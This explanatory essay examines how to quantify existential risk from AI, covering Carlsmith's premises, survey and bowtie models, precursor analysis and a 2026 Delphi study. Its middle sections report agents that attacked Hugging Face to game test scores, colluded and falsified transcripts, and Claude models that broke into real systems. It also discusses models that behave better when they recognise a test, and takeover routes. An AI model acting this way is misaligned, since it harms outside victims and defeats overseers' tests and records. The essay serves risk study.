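| Some APS systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
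| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. For the third premise, he expects it to be very difficult to make an APS system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will encounter, and tests should expose many of the dangerous systems unless those systems hide their intentions. For the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the defeat of humanity. People might respond to a disaster of that size with bans and new safety rules, as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

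These probabilities are considered judgements, and moderate changes to them have a large effect on the result. Lowering every probability by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. It would be hard to prove that 40% is a better figure for the third premise than 30% or 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures give results from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

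In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He does not appear to have published new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he revised. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming could almost account for the new estimate alone, because if the first two premises are certain, the probabilities of the other four multiply to 9.9%.

Splitting the estimate makes it easier to criticise. Someone who thinks 5% is absurd can name the premise they reject, which they could not do with the single figure that Hubinger posted. Researchers can also look for evidence on each premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) turns Carlsmith's premises into a related set of claims, including one that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

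### Linked steps and missing routes

A common objection is that the steps are correlated, so nobody should multiply them. But multiplication is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Carlsmith himself warns that people may not fully imagine those earlier steps when they estimate a later one. The fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage despite people's precautions. In that world, the systems are probably more capable, and governments less competent, than most people would guess today. Anyone who estimates the fifth premise's probability with today's world in mind will probably set it too low.

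Carlsmith also discusses what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Most people hesitate to give very high probabilities, so adding premises tends to push the result down. If someone never goes above 90%, an argument with ten premises can reach at most 35%, and one with twenty can reach at most 12%, whatever the subject. As a check, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak reassurance, because he already knew the answer from the longer version. Using fewer premises also has a danger, since it can hide how many things have to happen.

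Carlsmith's chain also leaves out other routes to existential catastrophe. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. The chain is like one path through an event tree, whereas a full fault tree would have an OR gate at the top with many routes below it. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises, and he leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems that they control. He therefore describes his estimate as a lower bound, but if his six figures are too high, the true risk could be below 5% even with the missing routes included.

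Others list the conditions for survival instead of disaster. Nate Soares argues that many things have to go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. If there were six of them, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, humanity would have a 53% chance of survival and a 47% chance of catastrophe. Someone with fully consistent beliefs would get the same risk from either list. In practice, people who are unsure tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long list of conditions for disaster makes the risk look small and a long list of conditions for survival makes it look large. Doing the calculation both ways is a useful check, because a large gap between the answers would show that the estimate depends heavily on which list is used.

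### Uncertainty about each step

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a writer with a background in health economics, who uses the name Froolow, tried to account for uncertainty about each step and arrived at a much lower risk. Froolow surveyed 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes people build artificial general intelligence and sets no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

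Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked a random respondent's answer to each question and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean, a type of average that gives very low values a lot of influence, was 1.6%, which Froolow presented as the best estimate.

The results tend to be low because a single low answer makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and no later answer can raise that, since none can exceed 100%.

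But for a decision about a single event, the ordinary average is the right one to use, and the geometric mean can be far lower. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the ordinary average is about 10% and the geometric mean is 1.4%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* demonstrates the same point with Carlsmith's own figures. As its modellers added more uncertainty around each of his six probabilities, the median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the ordinary average hardly changed. When they considered a model in which survival depends on several successes, the effect went the other way, and more uncertainty made catastrophe look more likely. Being less sure of the inputs is therefore not a reason to feel safer. The modellers explain this with a standard formula for two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*:

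E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here E is the average, and cov, the covariance, measures how much *x* and *y* tend to be high or low together. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and the average of their product is the product of their averages, however uncertain each quantity is.

People's answers about AI are probably correlated, though. Suppose an optimist gives each of two steps a 10% chance and a pessimist gives each a 90% chance. Multiplying the steps gives risks of 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Froolow's method would also combine the optimist's answer for one step with the pessimist's answer for the other, which lowers the average to 25%. The difference of 16 percentage points is the covariance between the answers. Froolow concedes that the method breaks down when answers are correlated, and the modellers did not include correlation either.

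Froolow's survey may be most useful for showing where people disagreed. The 14 respondents who described themselves as experts largely agreed with the rest about most of the steps, but not about whether AI that had begun to do serious damage would go on to disempower humanity. The experts gave this an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group. The survey was small and its respondents chose to take part, but it suggests a more specific question to study than whether AI will kill everyone.

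### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method that Rasmussen's team pioneered, does not transfer easily to AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, each with its own failure rate. Nobody can divide a modern AI system this way, and it may also fail in ways that nobody has diagrammed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

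Wisakanto and colleagues start with the AI system's features instead of a list of well-known dangers. Assessors examine what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They ask how both its strengths and its weaknesses could cause harm. They then trace the steps forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible.

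The assessors choose broad bands of likelihood and severity, as the United Kingdom's National Risk Register does, instead of exact probabilities. They also write down their evidence and assumptions. The uncertainty grows quickly when they combine bands. If each of five steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of all five could be anything from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100,000. The written assumptions may be more valuable than the final band, because other people can check them and see which ones new evidence has overturned.

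### A bowtie model of loss of control

A bowtie diagram combines the two kinds of tree. On the left, a fault tree leads from several threats to one central event. On the right, an event tree leads from that event to its consequences. Barriers on both sides may stop things from getting worse.

A model from June 2026 uses this format to estimate the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats, including AI that improves itself rapidly, AI that deceives its developers and people who misuse AI as a weapon. Each threat has a starting probability, and each barrier has a probability of failing. For deception, the starting probability is 20%, and the barriers are training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it and better methods of alignment. The chance of losing control by this route is:

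0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The modellers added up the six routes and ran 1,000 simulations with a range for each input. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That range is very narrow for something nobody has observed. The modellers took their inputs from Carlsmith, Toby Ord, RAND, surveys of AI researchers and similar sources, not from failure records. They note that for many of the barriers no source gives a figure, so they inferred one. They also point out that their result agrees with expert estimates, but this is to be expected because they built it from expert estimates.

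The range is narrow because the simulation picks each input separately, so high and low values tend to cancel out. When the modellers moved all six starting probabilities to the low or high end together, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. They did not test the effect of barriers tending to fail together, although an AI system that can fool its monitors may well be able to fake good behaviour during training too. If the barriers on each route failed together as often as their probabilities allow, the same inputs would give about 38%.

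The modellers' conclusion about severity is also wrong. They report an average severity of 1.85 out of 10 if humans lose control, and infer that the later barriers would usually limit the damage. But the figure is low mainly because their formula also multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the total is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum.

### Why loss of control is harder to model than cyberattacks

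Jackson and colleagues listed unsolved problems in AI risk modelling after a workshop with 22 experts. Several of these problems affect models of cyberattacks as well as models of loss of control. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but general-purpose AI systems do many kinds of work in many settings, so nobody can list all their possible failures or misuses in advance. Even in cybersecurity, analysts model only some of the possible attacks, so their estimate of the total risk is likely to be too low and cannot show that an AI system is safe.

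Another shared problem is that a model's inputs can be correlated. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet most models treat these abilities as independent. A model with five inputs has 10 possible links between pairs, Carlsmith's six premises have 15, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Estimating every link would require even more figures for which analysts have no data.

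Models of both risks also go out of date as AI improves and defenders respond. The workshop participants generally thought analysts should update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates.

Analysts have no past catastrophes against which to check their models of cyber risk or loss of control, but they can test parts of a cyber model. For example, they can give novice hackers an AI system, measure how much better they do and compare the result with the model's estimate. For loss of control, they can test some of an AI system's abilities, but they can't test whether humanity would regain control of a system that had escaped.

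Cybersecurity analysts also have MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use, which helps different teams describe an attack in the same steps. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no equivalent catalogue, and no history from which to compile one.

The most important difference is that in a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system may deliberately evade its safeguards. Human hackers do this too, but they do not usually supply the evidence for the risk assessment. Analysts test an AI system to find out whether it is dangerous, and unlike a faulty pump, the system may be able to behave better during the test. Some analysts also use AI to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that as AI systems become better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could become biased in ways that serve the systems' own aims.

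Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures. Analysts can be more confident in the results if they agree, and any differences show which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters already combine models this way. But agreement means little when the models share inputs. The bowtie model uses Carlsmith's figures, so it cannot independently support his estimate.

The bowtie modellers also ranked the safeguards, which can be useful even if a model's estimate of total risk is unreliable. Better alignment methods changed the modelled risk most, followed by international rules and off-switches, with licensing last. But alignment methods appear on three of the diagram's six routes and licensing on only one, so the diagram's structure determined much of the ranking.

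## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

The bowtie modellers had to infer the failure rates of many of their barriers because nobody had measured them. Nuclear engineers also lack data, because meltdowns are rare, and they partly make up for it by studying precursors, which are observed events that contain some, but not all, of the steps of a larger accident. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without permission. If those break-ins are precursors of a loss of control, analysts can use observed events as well as opinion.

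### How engineers learn from near misses

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Luckily the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about twenty minutes someone closed a backup valve. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, but this reactor was close to full power, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve.

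The NRC began scoring such events in 1979. For each one, analysts take the plant's event tree, mark everything that failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would have failed too. If *c* is that chance for a single event and *T* is the number of years of reactor operation the analysts have watched, then roughly:

accident rate = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n) / T

Suppose that in 1,000 years of reactor operation, nine events each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a meltdown, and a tenth had a 1 in 50 chance. These probabilities add up to 0.029, which gives an estimate of one meltdown in about 34,000 years of operation, even though none has occurred. The tenth event accounts for more than two-thirds of the total, so counting incidents without considering how close each came to a meltdown would miss most of the risk.

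The method works only if the near miss and the accident share causes, as they did at the two plants, and if analysts know which barriers against an accident remained. When two airliners nearly collide, investigators likewise need to know what put the planes on the same path and whether a controller, a cockpit alarm or luck kept them apart.

### Three degrees of losing control

Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so there is nothing to count beforehand. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues replaced this all-or-nothing outcome with a scale of three degrees of loss of control. They read 130 works on the future of AI, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of it, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

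| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | An AI system deletes a database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and recovery is slow |
| Strict loss of control | The worst possible harm, which nobody can ever reverse | Human extinction |

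Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control using a threshold from the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided which events were serious enough to matter nationally. A cyberattack on data qualified if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, which Stix and colleagues raise to about $1.4 billion for inflation. Floods and earthquakes qualified at $100 million, and using that threshold would have put the line more than ten times lower.

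Stix and colleagues classify the AI failures seen so far as deviations. They do not count these as loss of control, but they think some could be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. Researchers can therefore observe the lower part of the scale and track whether incidents are becoming more serious.

The 12 scenarios leave a wide gap above the threshold. The least costly would cost about $30 billion, more than twenty times the threshold, and four end in extinction. Stix and colleagues also use the same dollar figure to measure how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. An AI system that did little damage but that nobody could switch off would rate as mild on this scale, although it might be the most alarming precursor.

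The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, gives more weight to whether people can still step in. Its researchers use five levels of severity, described in IST's *Q&A* (2026). At level 3, several warning signs may appear together, but people can still correct the system. At level 4, people start to lose that ability, and the system may be hiding its actions or working against its safeguards.

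### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

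OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

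The investigators studied only one week of activity, and their data did not include all of it. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked. Engineers investigating a mechanical failure do not face this problem, because a broken part cannot alter its own maintenance records.

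Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller than the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compared it with the typical cheating known six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test or open a file of answers, and felt that the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra worries that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of this within six months. Newer models could then join the operation while the company handed them more and more of its work. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

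"More than 50% of the way" is a judgement about distance, not a 50% chance of arriving, and it depends on how someone measures the distance. The July agents offer some evidence about one of RAND's four conditions for extinction, the ability to deceive, since they cooperated on a large scale and tried to fool an automated scorer. But they were seeking test scores, they ran on OpenAI's computers, and METR's account does not describe them controlling anything like a weapon or a chemical plant. One reader of Cotra's post listed possible routes to a takeover, including a robot coup and a biological weapon, and thought most of them would not be available within six months.

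The break-in looks like a deviation on Apollo's scale, because nothing METR describes suggests losses near $1.4 billion. It is harder to place on IST's scale. It involved concealment and a real victim, which are signs of level 4, but it ended, which suggests that people could still intervene.

### Is it a precursor?

Another reader of Cotra's post proposed a simpler explanation than "rogue agency": the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating with others or hiding information helped it do so. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) likewise calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. That complaint is reasonable, but a malfunction can be a precursor to a disaster without any motive behind it, as the valve at Davis-Besse was.

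The simpler explanation may even make the incident more relevant, because Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that seek power as a means to something else. An agent that breaks into a company to improve its test score is a small example of that. But an analyst who calls the incident a precursor of a takeover would need reason to think that its cause could also produce a lasting attempt to gain power. The behaviour might instead appear only when an agent is scored on a task it cannot complete.

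METR wants investigations that could tell these possibilities apart. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. They would also establish which safeguards were active and whether an agent would have gone further under other circumstances. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

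The question about safeguards matters because it is not clear what ended the July attack. Activity fell after many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why they stopped. If a safeguard halted them, it might work again, but if the runs reached a time limit, the next group of agents might have longer. Without knowing why the runs stopped, an analyst cannot give the incident a value of *c* for the precursor formula to add up.

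Lists such as the AI Incident Database do not record how often AI systems behaved well, which makes it hard to calculate how often they fail. Anthropic has tried to supply that figure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

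Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic had found three of the four incidents in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That rate is about 1 in 47,000, roughly 2,500 times higher. A year of operation is an obvious unit for measuring how often a nuclear plant has accidents, but nobody has agreed on a unit for AI agents. The most useful one might be an occasion when an agent had both the means and a reason to do harm.

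### A company's case that the risk is low

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In February, Anthropic had rated the same risk as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

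Anthropic breaks its case into claims, much as Carlsmith did. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone noticing. It adds that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that Anthropic set out this argument more formally than its arguments about biological weapons and automated research. This makes the argument easier to criticise, but each claim still needs evidence.

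METR examined the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

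Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but did neither.

The reason for METR's verdict matters at least as much as the verdict. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, their safety depends on a limit that AI companies are spending billions of dollars to remove. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have more than doubled between 15 July, the last day Anthropic's report covers, and 20 November, when they published their findings. The ability to complete longer tasks does not necessarily make a model more dangerous, but a safety assessment based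 on July's capabilities needs to be updated regularly.

METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI speeds up its own development. METR had much more access to private data for this review. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

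These verdicts do not contradict Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, because METR was not assessing models that nobody has built.

### Models that suspect a test

Much of the evidence for Anthropic's rating comes from observing models in tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment. It was also the subject of METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, as METR explains in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

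To see why it matters, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model always passes the evaluator's test, while a dangerous one that suspects nothing passes one time in five. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 5%:

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.048

Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test nine times in ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It will pass 92% of the time, and a model that passes still has about a 19% chance of being dangerous. The evaluator therefore learns almost nothing from the same result. A safe model may recognise the test just as often, so recognising it does not on its own prove bad intentions.

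Bad results can also mislead. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that nothing around it was real, and it might have acted differently if it had known that the computers belonged to real organisations. But agents that treat the real world as a simulation can still do damage.

Ordinary use provides evidence from outside staged tests. METR's confidence about Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of use without a major incident. But a few weeks without an incident are weak evidence about rare events. If major incidents happened once a year on average, there would still be a 93% chance of seeing none in any given four weeks.

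### Why the same evidence can leave people further apart

Suppose one person shares the median AI expert's estimate from the 2022 tournament, a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and another shares the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Both learn of an incident that they agree is three times as likely if the danger is real as it is if the danger is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is easiest to use with odds:

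new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real

A 3% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 97. Multiplying by three gives 9 to 97, and 9 / (9 + 97) is about 8.5%. For the other person, odds of 0.38 to 99.62 become 1.14 to 99.62, or about 1.1%.

| Evidence | Starts at 3% | Starts at 0.38% | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| 3 times as likely if the danger is real | 8.5% | 1.1% | 8.1 |
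| 27 times as likely (three independent pieces) | 46% | 9.3% | 8.1 |
| 10,000 times as likely | 99.7% | 97% | 8.1 |

Both people have responded correctly to the evidence, yet the gap between their percentages has grown from 2.6 points to 7.4. The ratio of their odds stays the same, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number. Further evidence of danger would bring their percentages together again only if it were overwhelming. Evidence against danger can also bring them together. After evidence 100 times as likely if there is no danger as if there is, they would be at about 0.03% and 0.004%, and most people would no longer notice the disagreement.

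The "three times" is invented, and people disagree about the real number as well. A sceptic might say that agents trying to raise a test score would have attacked Hugging Face whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. The evidence is then equally likely either way, so the sceptic's estimate stays at 0.38%. Someone else could lower their estimate, because an early scare can make companies more careful. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents.

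Analysts can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by the same partner. If each incident is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, treating the four as independent would multiply the odds of the danger by 81. Because the incidents share so much of their cause, multiplying by a number close to three would be more reasonable.

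### Evidence that could narrow the gap

Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on those tests.

Before an investigation or experiment, people on both sides could start by stating how they would respond to each possible result. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project did something like this. They said their estimate would rise about tenfold if testers found that AI could survive and spread on its own, which implies that they considered such a finding about ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The Hugging Face investigation did not test for this ability.

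Experiments on causes would also help. If researchers identified the training that produced the July behaviour, they could train a similar model without it and observe both models in unfamiliar situations. The sceptic's explanation would become more plausible if the behaviour disappeared everywhere. If it kept returning in new forms after each repair, it would be more plausible that the behaviour shares a cause with more serious failures.

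Researchers can also measure how good their tests are. One team can train a model to have a hidden fault and give it to a second team that doesn't know what the fault is, or whether there is one. If the second team finds the fault in 15 of 20 faulty models, the test has a miss rate of about a quarter, at least for faults of that kind. That figure would replace the guess about how often a dangerous model passes. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training could be harder to find than deliberate ones.

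Companies could test their barriers in a similar way, by planting examples of misbehaviour and recording how often their monitors detect it and how long it takes to stop the system. An analyst could use those figures to begin estimating *c* for a real incident. Outside researchers would need to see the results, including the failures, so that readers would not have to rely on the company's own account.

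All of this evidence concerns the early steps of a catastrophe. The experts in Froolow's survey disagreed with the other respondents about a later step, from serious damage to the disempowerment of humanity, and no company can safely test that step.

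## Measuring extinction on the same scale as other losses

Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction, and how much on preventing fraud or unemployment, needs a common measure of these losses. Dutch engineers face a similar problem with floods, and count each death as 6.7 million euros to weigh lives against the cost of a dike. To compare extinction with other losses, researchers have tried levels of severity and sums of money.

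### One method for 24 risks

In June 2026, Saeri, Noetel and co-authors published a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to take part. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

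The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could add their reasons. In October they saw the spread of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own. They did the same in November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

The research group MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the question that experts answered. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely a given risk was to cause each level between 2025 and 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, environmental damage and loss of privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds, experts had to use the highest level that any kind reached.

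The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices and take no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept that description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

| Risk | Raters | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
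|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | at least 5% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | above 11% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | above 12% | 12% |

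Under business as usual, the average chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five of them and did not fall below 5% for any.

The researchers ranked the risks by average severity, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. False information came fifth and misalignment did not make the top five, although the experts thought misalignment was more likely to end in catastrophe. Averaging the levels can produce this result because it treats every step on the scale as equal. Suppose one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm, which means at most 99 deaths, and scores 3. Another has a 25% chance of catastrophe and otherwise causes only "minor" harm, so it scores 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.75. The second risk ranks lower, although its expected toll would be 250,000 deaths if the catastrophe killed a million people.

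### What counts as catastrophic

Economists compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use values of roughly this size. Economists estimate the value from surveys and from the extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs. It is a price for small reductions in risk, not the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

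With that figure, the deaths and the financial losses at each level of the scale turn out to be far apart.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Value of the deaths at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | None |
| Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | None |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | $10 million to $990 million |
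| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to $10 trillion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | More than $10 trillion |

A million deaths are valued at $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial loss that reaches the same level. The deaths of all eight billion people would be valued at $80,000 trillion, or 800,000 times that financial loss. Economists usually apply lower values in poorer countries, where people have less money to spend on safety, but even with values ten times lower, a single level would include losses that differ by a factor of 80,000.

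The top level of physical harm is defined as "more than 1 million deaths or existential threat to humanity", so extinction has no level of its own. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion and count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. Carlsmith compares $1 trillion to six Hurricane Katrinas, or about $170 billion each, so a single Katrina would also count as catastrophic.

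In a separate comment, a panellist wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", a figure apparently reached by spreading $100 billion over five years. On that reading, many small frauds can add up to a catastrophe without any disaster. The panellist who gave the example of the software engineers also asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale does not cover. The researchers created this gap when they raised the top threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some harms already exceeded that amount every year.

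Panellists also disagreed about what to compare the harm with. One gave the example of a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so those patients miss out on transplants. It was unclear whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what the next-best test would cause. Security analysts settle this by estimating a baseline without AI, but the Delphi question did not specify one.

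The headline figures are therefore easy to misread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of mass harm that "could kill millions", but the 21.5% also covers outcomes in which nobody dies and the loss is financial. With mitigations, inequality and unemployment scored 11% and misalignment 9%. This doesn't show that the experts thought unemployment was more likely to cause extinction, because unemployment can reach the top level through lost wages alone, while the catastrophes people usually associate with misalignment include extinction.

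Noetel and co-authors acknowledge that entries at the same level may not be equivalent. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime, which shares the top level with a million deaths, might belong closer to 100 million deaths. They recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. A simpler improvement would be to split the top level at 10 million, 100 million and a billion deaths, and ask about extinction separately.

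### Why the tournament's figures are so much lower

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Estimates of the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, according to Noetel and co-authors. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is more than 60 times the highest of those estimates.

The tournament and Delphi estimates could both be right. Any disaster that kills 800 million people also kills a million, so a death toll of at least 800 million can't be more likely than one of at least a million. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of killing at least a million people, and that the chance falls to a fifth with each tenfold rise in the death toll. The chance of at least 800 million deaths is then about 0.19%, which is within the tournament's range. The Delphi threshold is lower than even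 a million deaths, because financial losses or lost rights can meet it without anyone dying.

The definitions probably do not explain the whole gap. The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and about half its participants were superforecasters. The Delphi panelists were specialists in AI risk who rated the risks they worked on, and some had nominated themselves. Noetel and co-authors warn that such people may be more worried than other experts and less well calibrated than forecasters. Nearly four-fifths of the panel were from Europe or North America.

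The researchers report that the panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks without historical rates, such as misalignment. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If such experts share a bias, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the biased average.

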